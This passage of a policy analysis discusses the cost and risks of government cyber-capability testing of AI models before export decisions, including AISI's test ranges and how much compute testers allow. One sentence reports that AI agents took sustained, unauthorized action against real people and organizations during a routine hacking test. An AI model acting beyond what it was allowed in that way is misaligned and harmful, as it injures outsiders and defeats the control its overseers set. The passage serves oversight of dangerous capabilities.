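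The computation for these tests is cheap. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000, and AISI tested that model in four days. The skilled staff and the test itself are expensive. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on their first attempts. A government that wanted to raise its cut-off as open models improved would always need several harder ranges in preparation, and would need to do similar work for biology.

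Testing also carries risks. Officials need a version of the model without safeguards, which gives thieves another place to steal it from. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking test. It has since tightened its security.

Officials would also have to decide how much later improvement to allow for. A model that fails a test today may pass next year with better tools or a larger budget, after BIS has let its weights leave the country. Testers should therefore give the model the most computation that a likely buyer could afford, even if some models then need a license for abilities few customers would ever use.
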